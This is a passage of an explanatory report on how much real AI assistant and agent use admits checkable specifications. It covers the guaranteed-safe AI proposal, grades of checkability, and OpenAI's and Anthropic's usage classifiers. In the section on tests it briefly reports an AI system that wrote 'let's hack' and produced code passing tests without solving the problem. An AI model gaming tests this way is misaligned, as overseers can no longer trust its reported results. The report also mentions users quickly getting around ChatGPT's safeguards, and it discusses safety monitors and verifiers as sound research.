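# How much real AI assistant and agent use can be formally specified

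## What counts as a checkable task

The formalizable share of AI use is the fraction of the tasks people give to AI assistants and agents that can be given a checkable specification, meaning a written condition that determines whether an output meets the whole request and that someone can apply without asking for the user's opinion. An assistant is a chat system such as ChatGPT or Claude. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as files, browsers and command lines. The share depends on what is counted, since a day-long coding session and a question about boiling eggs are each one conversation but differ greatly in number of messages, amount of output and value. It also depends on assumptions, because studies of AI usage label topics, intents and outputs but not checkability, so every estimate requires a judgement about how many tasks of each kind a written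 condition could cover.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation means making sure that the specification and the finished system fit what the user, the developer or society needs ("did I build the right system?"). Verification means showing that the system meets the specification ("did I build the system right?"). Formal verification does this by mathematical proof, and it cannot start until somebody has written the specification in a machine-readable language.

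### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

The share of AI use that can be formally specified matters most to people who want mathematical guarantees about AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods for giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. At best, the guarantee is a proof that the system will always meet some condition. Failing that, it may be a sound upper bound on the probability that the system violates the condition. The methods use three parts to produce the guarantee: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

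The AI system itself enters the scheme as a policy, π, which takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a prediction of the next state and of what the system will observe. That prediction is a set of probability distributions, where a weather forecast would give only one, because some uncertainty is of a kind nobody can honestly put a single number on. The safety specification, ψ, takes the policy and the world model together and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the condition is "never hit a pedestrian", the number could be the probability that the policy keeps to it in the modelled world. Working that number out exactly may be hopeless, so the verifier, V, takes the same policy and model and returns a set of values as its answer or estimate.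 In symbols:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

Here S, A and O are the sets of possible states, actions and observations, and Π and M are the sets of all policies and all world models. Δ denotes probability distributions over a set, and P denotes its subsets. The system counts as guaranteed safe when the verifier's output falls within a range that people have declared acceptable.

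One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in the respects that matter and free of certain listed kinds of security hole. The world model is small, consisting of the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. Even here, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that equivalence is easy to define only in some cases, since the two programs may have very different structures. In their example of a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is an English sentence about precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. A prover could not work with these as they stand.

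Because of the difference between those examples, it is doubtful how much of general-purpose AI the proposal can cover. Writing specifications is routine for automatic controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it is often feasible for ordinary software and for AI built for one domain. It gets harder as the range of situations a system must handle grows. For example, a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would depend on facts about the person and the world that only a very detailed model would contain. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what harm is. Since verification requires a specification, the full three-part guarantee could cover a great deal of AI use if most requests resemble code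 translation, but only a small part if most resemble the chatbot case.

The best-funded attempt to build such a system, a programme run since mid-2024 by the British public funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), has already narrowed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the part meant to produce a general-purpose workflow as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because many of the needed AI capabilities would probably arrive soon anyway. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, its current director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. None of these reasons concerns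 specification, but the programme now focuses on software, the field where people best know how to write specifications.

### Five grades

Requests fall into five grades, depending on how precisely someone can specify what counts as success. A request is proof-checkable if someone can state the condition for success in a formal language and prove that the output meets it in all relevant cases. It is test-checkable if a program can run the output and accept or reject it on chosen cases. It is reference-checkable if someone can compare the output with a source or answer they take as correct. It is judgment-graded if a person or model has to interpret the criteria, such as those in a marking rubric. It has no stated standard if it implies no condition for success beyond the user's own response.

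| Request | What would settle it | Grade | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | The output is in order and holds exactly the items of the input | Proof-checkable | Narrow and broad share |
| Fix a failing program | The tests that failed now pass, and the others still do | Test-checkable | Narrow and broad share |
| Find a train time | The timetable | Reference-checkable | Broad share only |
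| Translate a contract clause | A reader of both languages decides whether the meaning survives | Judgment-graded | Neither |
| Improve a cover letter | A reader weighs clarity, tone and fit with the job | Judgment-graded | Neither |
| Talk about a bad day | The person's own response | No stated standard | Neither |

The narrow share includes only proof-checkable and test-checkable tasks, while the broad share also includes reference-checkable ones. The gap between them could be large, because people often want an assistant to look things up, and the accuracy of those answers depends on the source.

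People who train models already divide tasks in much the same way. One common method rewards a model whenever an automatic check accepts its answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the subjects where this works, along with their checkers: proof software and symbolic algebra for mathematics, unit tests for code, and database lookup for factual questions. Elsewhere, according to *Compute as Teacher* (2025), equally strong answers can be expressed in too many ways for any fixed rule to recognise them all. The remedy is to have one model write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria and a separate model judge each answer by it. The resulting score is often useful, but it does not settle whether an answer is acceptable, as a specification must, because another judge can read the same criterion differently.

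*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that if users disagree at all about the right output, no deterministic verifier, meaning one that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, can be perfectly accurate across the task. A verifier that agrees with most users most of the time may still be all a company needs, unless it needs a guarantee. The paper also shows that a task can have exactly one right answer for every input and still be infeasible to compute, so a checkable task is not always feasible to check.

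The contract clause is the most arguable entry in the table. Judging whether an English sentence has the same legal force as a German one takes interpretation, and two competent translators will produce different wordings that are both fine. The comparison could also be called a reference check, since the original text is a source. Checking names, dates and sums of money is a reference check in any case. If an official translation exists and the user wants that one, the request moves up a grade. Anyone whose estimate of the share depends heavily on translation should state how they classified it.

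*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks by where the condition they test comes from and by what a pass guarantees. In this ranking, a pass in open-world fact-checking guarantees at most that the answer is correct against an independent source. A check can show that nothing has been missed only for properties that can be specified formally. The paper is a single-author preprint with modest experiments, but its distinction holds for the train time example. A timetable can confirm that the 9:14 exists and that no earlier train is listed, but it doesn't include disruptions such as a signal failure that morning.

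Economists have long drawn a similar line for contracts. *What Info Is Verifiable?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that people can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged, since a court can establish that it rained. An assistant's reply to someone who has had a bad day may be very good or very bad, but no third party could establish which.

### Whole requests, unwritten conditions and safe answers

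The formalizable share includes only tasks whose whole request has a checkable condition. Suppose a user wants a cover letter improved and kept to one page. A program can reject a letter that runs to two pages, but it can't confirm that a one-page letter is improved. Such mixed requirements are common in training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a method that extracts a checklist from each instruction and gives some items to a program and the rest to an AI judge. Counting every request with at least one checkable item would inflate the share, because almost every request with a word limit would qualify.

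A task can also be formally specifiable even if nobody has written the specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) treats the lack of formal specifications as a key bottleneck in checking AI-written code, and uses a small example to show why writing them takes work. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Each reading can be stated exactly, but only the user knows which is right, so the user may have to help write the specification. This fits the definition, which excludes only conditions that need the user's opinion again when they are applied.

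Machines do not yet write these conditions reliably either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. To train agents that operate graphical interfaces, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires each task to come with a program that returns 0 on the computer's starting state and 1 on a finished state. A wrong checker can meet this requirement. If the task is to rename a report and delete the old drafts, a checker that looks only for the new name returns 0 before the work and 1 after it, but it would also pass an agent that left every draft in place. *UI-Mate* therefore has a further stage that tests whether the checker captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference. The share counts every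 task that admits a specification, even if nobody has yet written and tested one, so it is well above what any developer could verify today.

Safety needs its own condition, because a working script can leak passwords and a refusal can be harmless without completing the task. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, and their code-translation example puts equivalence and security into one specification. For measuring the share of tasks that can be formally specified, it is better to keep correctness and safety separate. Dantas and colleagues do this with a "Safe Success Rate", the fraction of all tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that also satisfies the safety property. In one study they review, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5 percent of tasks ended both safe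 and correct. The study covered only agents handling transactions, and the figure may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that tasks get done.

The formalizable share concerns only correctness. A high share would not make AI use safe, and formal methods would still be useful if the share were low, because a rule such as "never delete a file outside this folder" can be checked whatever the task.

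### Why a passed test is weaker than a proof

Test-checkable and proof-checkable tasks both count towards the narrow share, but they give different amounts of assurance. A test covers finitely many inputs, and a proof covers all of them. Consider a sorting program that throws away repeated values before it sorts. It passes every test whose lists happen to contain no repeats, and there can be a million such tests. An attempted proof that the output holds exactly the items of the input would fail at once. (If the request is only to sort one particular list, there is one relevant case, and running the check on it settles the matter as well as any proof.)

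The gap widens when a system adapts to its tests. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a documented case of an AI system that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and produced programs that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. Testing whole AI systems has the same weakness. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before release, and users got around its precautions within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. A standardised set of tests is at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much it has not yet covered.

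A proof that a program meets its specification is useful only if the specification captures what the program should do. Lahiri gives a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It requires that everything in the result appear in both inputs and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification doesn't require every common element to be in the result, an omission that an automated check found.

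Even a proof of the right statement about an output doesn't establish what will happen when the output is used. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while people usually worry about outcomes. A proof that a program computes a drug dose by the prescribed formula does not show that the nurse typed in the right weight. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware they run on. A proof-checkable request therefore supplies the specification, but most of the world model still has to be built.

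That model will have errors, and they compound. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a condition proven over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and about 37 percent after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. This seems right, though someone still has to inspect them. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, people will increasingly have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. Ammann also wants software that continually compares what a running system observes with what its model predicted, so that people learn of a mismatch while there is still time to act.

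## How chat logs are turned into task shares

Estimating the share of use that can be formally specified requires counts of how often people make each kind of request. The best counts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which hold the logs of ChatGPT and Claude. Each company uses a language model to label conversations by topic, purpose or output, and publishes the percentages. The percentages depend on which conversations the company samples, what it counts as one item, and how often the model picks the wrong label.

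### One message through OpenAI's pipeline

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations at random from May 2024 to June 2025 for *How People Use ChatGPT*, then picked one message at random from each. Privacy Filter, an OpenAI language model, removes personal details. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then labels the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context because some messages are unclear alone. In the paper's example, a user types "10 more" after asking for activities to do with teenagers. The pipeline cuts each message off at 5,000 characters, since very long inputs can make classification less consistent. No researcher reads the text.

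The cut-off has little effect on topic labels, because a hundred lines of Python are enough to show that a request is about programming. It would matter more for checkability labels. If the test comes at the end of a long paste, the cut-off removes the only part that makes the request test-checkable.

GPT-5 mini records whether the message looks work-related and whether the user is Asking (wanting information or advice), Doing (wanting an output) or Expressing (wanting neither). It also assigns the message one of 24 categories, which the researchers group into seven topics, and one of 332 work activities from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. A separate classifier, running on the larger GPT-5, predicts from the user's next message whether the answer satisfied them. GPT-5 mini would probably label "Still fails" as work-related, Doing, and computer programming.

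Each message gets only one category, even if it contains several requests. If a user asks for a repaired function and an apology to the client, the classifier has to assign the message to one of them. If it labels the message as programming, the label won't show that the message also asks for an apology, which has no test.

### What the labels leave out

None of these labels indicates how easily a result can be checked. In the instructions Chatterji and colleagues gave the classifier, the sample requests under a single label range from tasks a program could test to tasks only a reader could judge.

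| Label | A sample request with a checkable condition | A sample request that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programming | Write a function that returns the first and last values of an array | Explain how inheritance works in Java |
| Data analysis | Give the mean, median and mode of a dataset | Summarise the key findings of a survey |
| Other media | Make a spreadsheet for mortgage payments | Make a video about goal kicks |
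| Asking | Name the president who followed Lincoln | Advise on what to look for in a health plan |
| Doing | Write the configuration files that package and run an app | Make an email more formal |

Asking whether a piece of code is in good style would also count as computer programming. OpenAI's grouping puts the mortgage spreadsheet under Multimedia, along with pictures, even though a program could check the spreadsheet's formulas.

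The Doing label is a poor guide to which requests can be checked. A Doing request produces something to check, but in the table the formal email needs a reader to judge it, while anyone can look up Lincoln's successor. The boundary between two of the seven topics, Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, is more useful. Seeking Information covers facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Practical Guidance covers answers fitted to one person, such as a training plan. This boundary is close to the line between reference-checkable and judgment-graded requests, though Seeking Information also includes shopping questions such as which streaming service is best.

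### How well the model's labels match people's

OpenAI staff tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share them for research. Three people labelled 149 messages, and two people assigned O*NET labels to 100. They saw the user's message and a one-sentence summary of what came before it, but not the chatbot's answer, because answers are long and evaluating them can take an expert. The test therefore shows whether the classifiers labelled requests correctly, not whether anyone could have checked the answers.

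Chatterji and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two labellers agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80 percent of messages and would agree on 50 percent by chance, κ is 0.6. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

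| Label | Messages | κ between two people | κ between the model and the most common human label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or not | 149 | 0.66 | 0.83 (0.72 to 0.92) |
| Asking, Doing, Expressing | 149 | 0.60 | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.83) |
| Seven topics | 149 | 0.47 | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.65) |
| O*NET activity | 100 | 0.37 | No figure, as only two people labelled |
| User satisfaction | 149 | 0.20 | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |

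For work, intent and topic, the model agrees with the vote of three human labellers better than two people agree with each other. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because a vote evens out individual mistakes. A fairer test is to add the model as a fourth labeller and see whether agreement in the whole group changes. Adding it raises Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for larger groups, only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68 for work, from 0.60 to 0.63 for intent and from 0.46 to 0.48 for topic. The model labels about as well as one more person would, but people often disagree about a message's topic.

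How much a wrong label matters depends on how it is used. In one O*NET disagreement, a user writing a short story could be labeled as either developing artistic content or writing material for artistic purposes. The choice doesn't affect the formalizable share, since a reader has to judge the story either way. Topic errors matter more because they cluster between Seeking Information and Practical Guidance, where a wrong label is most likely to change the checkability grade. The model assigned Seeking Information less often than people did and Practical Guidance more often. If it does the same on ChatGPT's own messages, a broad share calculated from these topics will probably be too low.

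### Anthropic's tasks and outputs

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies AI use by job task. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude match a million conversations from the Claude.ai website and apps, and a million records from its API, to tasks in O*NET. The API is the interface through which customers' software calls Claude. Both samples came from one week in November 2025. The Claude.ai conversations matched more than 3,000 different tasks, so the categories are far finer than OpenAI's 24.

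The extra detail is of limited use here because O*NET describes what workers do but not how to tell whether they did it properly. Anthropic's own example is debugging, which could mean fixing a small error in one function or restructuring a whole codebase. A test that failed before the small fix and passes after it can show that the fix worked. Restructuring should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, which tests can check, and make the code easier to work with, which someone has to judge by reading it.

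The January report also introduced nine classifiers covering five aspects of use: how complex the task is, what skills it involves, whether it is for work, coursework or personal life, how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic validated them on Claude.ai by comparing their output with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had sent feedback, which gave staff permission to read them. It used internal and synthetic data to validate them for the API. Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy", meaning that a measure should rise when the real quantity does, and warns against treating the numbers as exact. It had also switched its classifying model from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 since the previous report. It calls the effect of such switches modest, but the switch could still account for a small change between reports.

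A classifier that Anthropic added in June 2026 is more useful for estimating checkability. It labels the main output of each conversation, which Anthropic calls an artifact, using more than 30 categories such as explanations, documents, recipes, database queries and apps. It found an artifact in 93 percent of conversations in Claude's chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The form of an output limits how people can check it. For example, they can run a database query against sample data, but they have no equivalent test for a poem. Even so, a query may run without error and still return the wrong customers, and the label does not record which customers the user wanted. The classifier also picks only one main output, so a conversation that produces both a script and a report on its results is counted under only one of them.

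The June report also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Anthropic, tasks that are easy to specify score low. Calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges are at the bottom, and apps, games and presentations are near the top. The rating would be a poor measure of how specifiable a task is, because it puts translation, which usually takes judgement, next to calculation, and it puts apps near the top, although developers test apps all the time. A specification can leave many choices open. For example, thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, and they all meet the same condition.

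### When Claude grades Claude

Claude judged that it had successfully completed 67 percent of tasks on Claude.ai and 49 percent of those in the API sample, but these figures don't show that anyone checked the work. Anthropic notes that the November conversations ran mostly on Sonnet 4.5, the same model that classified them. If Sonnet 4.5 overlooked that its code fails on an empty list, it may well overlook this again when it reads the transcript. Anthropic also compared several versions of the success classifier with human ratings, and a simple version did better than an elaborate one. However, a human rating isn't an independent check either if the rater read the transcript without running the code.

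Tasks that are easier to check may even be judged successful less often. Claude rated 78 percent of personal life management tasks as successful, against 61 percent for software development, where tests are most common. Anthropic attributes this to harder tasks failing more often. Software failures may also be easier to see. A broken program often produces an error message that the user pastes back into the chat, while a bad plan for the week usually hasn't gone wrong by the time the conversation ends. Each record in the API data is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a session, so it would not include a test run afterwards.

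Users also choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the success rate will overstate how often Claude would succeed on a random task.

OpenAI's satisfaction label has a very low kappa. It is also a guess at the user's opinion, and a checkable specification can't depend on that opinion. The label does partly reflect how users feel. Chatterji and colleagues compared it with about 60,000 answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-up, the classifier was 9.5 times as likely to rate the exchange good as bad, while after a thumbs-down it was about equally likely to give either rating.

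### Messages, conversations, users and tokens

Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they sample one message per conversation, so a long conversation counts no more than a short one. They weight the sample so that each day counts in proportion to its message volume, but describe no similar weight for conversation length. If 90 people each asked one factual question and ten people each sent ten messages about a program in a single conversation, programming would account for 100 of the 190 messages, or 53 percent, but their method would put it at about 10 percent. If programming conversations on ChatGPT run longer than average, the published share is lower than programming's true share of messages.

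Anthropic counts conversations on Claude.ai and prompt-reply pairs in the API. An agent that calls Claude 200 times through the API to finish one job leaves 200 unlinked records. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the same job might be a single session.

Task shares change again when they are measured in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's June data on work conversations, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation takes about a fifth as many. If ten conversations in a hundred built apps and the other ninety were explanations, apps would make up 10 percent of conversations but around 60 percent of tokens. Tokens are sometimes a rough guide to the value of the work, because conversations about better-paid occupations tend to use more of them. But there are large exceptions,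 such as pharmacists, who earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, while conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

Counting users gives everyone the same weight, which matters for ChatGPT because established users write more. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. For Claude, Anthropic has found that sampling by user gives much the same results as sampling by conversation.

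The right unit depends on the purpose. A company estimating how much computing a verifier would have to cover needs to count tokens, and a regulator who wants to know how many people rely on advice that nobody can check needs to count users.

### Who is missing

The 2025 ChatGPT study covers only consumer plans, not Business, Enterprise or Education accounts. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, closed or banned accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training.

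The absence of company accounts probably lowers the narrow share. *Signals individual data* (2026), OpenAI's monthly continuation of the study, acknowledges that leaving out enterprise accounts and the programming agent Codex "likely underrepresents business and technical use cases". These uses are the most likely to come with tests. One can only guess at the effect of the other omissions. Schoolchildren's maths homework often has a known answer, so leaving out minors may lower the share a little. Deleted conversations may be more personal than average, in which case leaving them out raises the share. Users who opt out of training could include both programmers protecting their employer's code and people discussing their health, so leaving them out could move the share either way.

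The monthly series uses 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI adds random noise to the published figures so that nobody can trace them back to a single message. The figures for a broad topic worldwide are more precise than those for one topic in one US state, which rely on a small part of the sample.

Anthropic leaves out conversations flagged for breaking its safety rules, and its API sample includes only traffic customers send it directly. To protect privacy, it hides any cell, such as one task in one country, with fewer than 15 conversations and 5 accounts. A group of similar requests needs at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts to appear. Requests for machine-checked proofs, the clearest candidates for the narrow share, could easily be too rare to show up.

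Researchers are now studying company use separately. The Decoder reports that Anthropic classified 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations in May 2026. Combining such studies is difficult because a sample's size need not reflect how much people use the product. Anthropic took a million records each from Claude.ai and the API in November 2025, so simply pooling them would give the two equal weight regardless of their actual traffic.

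### Correcting a share for wrong labels

A classifier's mistakes don't cancel out. Let p be the true share of messages in some category and q the share the classifier reports. Sensitivity, Se, is the fraction of messages in the category that the classifier labels correctly. Specificity, Sp, is the fraction of all other messages that it correctly keeps out. The reported share is made up of correct labels plus false alarms:

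q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a classifier assigns 10 percent of messages to a category, with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The true share is then 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9 percent. Out of 10,000 messages, 588 belong to the category, and the classifier correctly labels 529 of them. It also wrongly labels 471 of the other 9,412, for a total of 1,000. Nearly half of the labeled messages don't belong to the category, even though the classifier gets about 95 percent of all messages right.

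With sensitivity fixed at 90 percent, the true share depends on specificity as follows:

| Reported share | Specificity 95% | Specificity 97% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| 40% | 41.2% | 42.5% | 43.8% |

Misclassification distorts small categories most, because the many messages outside them produce false alarms. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent overstates any category whose true share is below one third and understates any above it. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this error. With 1.1 million messages, the random sampling error on a 10 percent share is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the correction in the example is about four points.

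This matters for the formalizable share because the most checkable categories on ChatGPT are small. Chatterji and colleagues classified 4.2 percent of messages as computer programming. Specificity for that label must be at least 95.8 percent, since otherwise false alarms alone would exceed the reported figure. If sensitivity is 90 percent, the true share would be 2.5 percent at a specificity of 98 percent and 3.6 percent at a specificity of 99 percent. A test on 149 messages is too small to distinguish these two specificities, because they differ by one or two mistakes.

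The true share could also be higher than the reported one. On WildChat, the model labeled fewer messages as Technical Help, the topic that contains programming, than people did. If it finds only 60 percent of programming messages and wrongly labels 0.5 percent of other messages as programming, a reported share of 4.2 percent means a true share of 6.2 percent. But the WildChat result may not hold for other chat logs, because the same classifier can undercount a category where it is common and overcount it where it is rare.

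More hand-labelling would narrow this range. Chatterji and colleagues ran their classifiers on 100,000 public WildChat messages and released the results. People could label a few thousand of these messages by hand, including many that the model did not classify as programming, and estimate the error rates for each category. They could also record whether each request has a checkable specification, information that neither company has published.

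## What people use chat assistants for

People use ChatGPT mainly for advice, help with writing, and facts. In Chatterji and colleagues' sample from May 2024 to June 2025, these three topics made up 78 percent of messages. Programming, mathematics and data analysis, where conditions for success are easiest to write down, together made up less than 8 percent. Technical work makes up a larger share of Claude use than of ChatGPT use. Neither company's figures include companion apps or models that people run on their own computers.

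### The mix on ChatGPT

The shares below are averages over the whole period, and each topic's share is the sum of its categories. Chatterji and colleagues give many of the smaller shares only in a chart, but *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well language models write step-by-step instructions, lists them as numbers.

| Topic | Share of messages | Categories within it |
|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.3% | Tutoring or teaching 10.2%, how-to advice 8.5%, health, fitness, beauty or self-care 5.7%, creative ideation 3.9% |
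| Writing | 28.1% | Editing or critiquing the user's text 10.6%, personal writing or communication 8.0%, translation 4.5%, arguments or summaries 3.6%, fiction 1.4% |
| Seeking Information | 21.3% | Specific information 18.3%, products to buy 2.1%, cooking and recipes 0.9% |
| Technical Help | 7.6% | Computer programming 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3.0%, data analysis 0.4% |
| Multimedia | 5.9% | Creating an image 4.2%, generating or retrieving other media 1.1%, analysing an image 0.6% |
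| Self-Expression | 4.3% | Greetings and chitchat 2.0%, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, games and role play 0.4% |
| Other or unknown | 4.5% | Questions about the model 0.4%, other or unclear 4.1% |

People asked ChatGPT to make pictures as often as they asked it about programming. In about two thirds of messages in the Writing category, the user supplied a text to be edited, translated or summarised, so there was at least an original to compare the result with.

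Tutoring accounts for more messages than all of Technical Help, and some of it is probably mathematics. Each message gets only one category, so a student's question about how to factor a quadratic could be counted as either tutoring or mathematical calculation. The 3.0 percent for calculation therefore probably leaves out some questions with a known answer.

The O*NET labels also suggest that little ChatGPT use is technical. Working with Computers accounts for 4.9 percent of messages, while 45.2 percent fall under three activities: getting information, interpreting it for others, and documenting or recording it. This only weakly confirms the programming figure, since the same model assigned both sets of labels.

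The average doesn't show the large differences between users. Chatterji and colleagues linked some ChatGPT accounts to publicly available job information and compared work messages across occupations. Technical Help made up 37 percent of work messages from people in computing jobs, 16 percent from engineers and scientists, and about 8 percent from everyone else. Writing made up 52 percent of work messages from managers and business staff. People whose job details are public may not be typical, but a software company and a law firm would clearly need different weights.

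### Asking, Doing and Expressing

Across the whole sample, people wanted information or advice somewhat more often than they wanted ChatGPT to produce something. At work the order reverses.

| Messages | Asking | Doing | Expressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, May 2024 to June 2025 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Work-related only | 35% | 56% | 9% |
| All, July 2024 | About 46% | About 46% | Just under 8% |
| All, late June 2025 | 51.6% | 34.6% | 13.8% |

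Most of the Doing at work is writing. Nearly 35 percent of all work messages ask ChatGPT to write or change a text, which is about 62 percent of the Doing messages. (The paper's introduction gives nearly three quarters, which doesn't fit the other two figures.)

Work messages about technical subjects divide evenly between Asking (why a function is slow, for example) and Doing (writing a function, for example). If all programming messages divide the same way, requests for code made up about 2 percent of ChatGPT use.

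Expressing covers 11 percent of messages, but the Self-Expression topic covers only 4.3 percent, so at least 60 percent of Expressing messages must belong to other topics. Many are probably remarks such as "thanks, that fixed it" at the end of a programming conversation. Such a message contains no task, so anyone calculating the share of tasks that have a specification must decide whether to count it. Leaving out every Expressing message would raise the share of Technical Help from 7.6 percent to 8.5 percent at most.

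In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* reported that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. That figure compares two settings, not two dates, despite the paper's title. In the 2025 sample, where about a third of messages were work-related, the published shares imply that Doing made up 56 percent of messages at work and about 32 percent elsewhere. The gap may have widened a little since then, but this doesn't show that Doing has grown overall. Doing's share of all messages fell over the one year for which Chatterji and colleagues published the split.

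### How ChatGPT's mix has changed

The topics changed a great deal in a year. The last column of the table below assumes that total messages grew fivefold, slightly less than the actual growth.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Approximate growth in number of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | 3 times |
| Practical Guidance | 29% | 29% | 5 times |
| Seeking Information | 14% | 24% | 9 times |
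| Technical Help | 12% | About 5% | 2 times |
| Multimedia | 2% | Just over 7% | 18 times |

People sent roughly twice as many technical messages in 2025 as in 2024, but the technical share fell by more than half because other uses grew faster. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programming may also have moved to code editors, to agents such as OpenAI's Codex, and to software that calls the models directly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from chat. The ChatGPT shares alone don't show how much of the fall came from programmers leaving and how much from new users asking about other things.

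The average of 4.2 percent for programming was therefore already out of date when the sample ended. If programming was still 55 percent of Technical Help in July 2025, it made up about 2.8 percent of messages by then. An estimate for chat alone should use the lower figure, while one for all AI use would also need to count what programmers now do with agents.

The share of work messages also fell, from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that this was mainly because existing users, including those who had signed up early, came to use ChatGPT more for things outside work, rather than because new users joined. The number of work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

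OpenAI has continued the series in its Signals data, and the October 2026 release covers messages up to September 2026. Writing is still the most common use at work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses Signals for comparison, puts it at 39.6 percent of work-related messages, almost the same as the 40 percent in July 2025. OpenAI found that in early 2026 work use was shifting somewhat from creating written and visual material to more specialised tasks, and that health-related documentation and information retrieval were among the fastest growing.

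Multimedia reached 7.8 percent of all messages in the second quarter of 2026, and in Brazil and Colombia it passed 10 percent. OpenAI calls it the fastest-growing use and links the rise to the image generator it released in April. But the share was already just over 7 percent in mid-2025, so it rose by less than a percentage point over the year. Either the share fell in between, or a change in labelling hides some of the growth.

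People also try more kinds of task as they get used to the product. OpenAI, using a newer classifier with 53 categories, reports that within six months of signing up, users double the number of distinct tasks they have tried. That number is cumulative, so it still includes image generation for someone who tried it once and never returned. It therefore reveals little about how people divide their time.

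*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the data for download under a licence that allows reuse, so anyone can recalculate the weights.

### What people get from Claude

Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Claude classify conversations by main output rather than topic. In chat and Cowork, the main output was an explanation in 17 percent of conversations, a document or report in 15 percent, and guidance in 11 percent. In broader groups, about a third of conversations produced conversational outputs such as explanations, another third produced written deliverables, and about a sixth produced code and other technical work.

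The outputs depend heavily on why people are using Claude:

| Purpose | Most common outputs |
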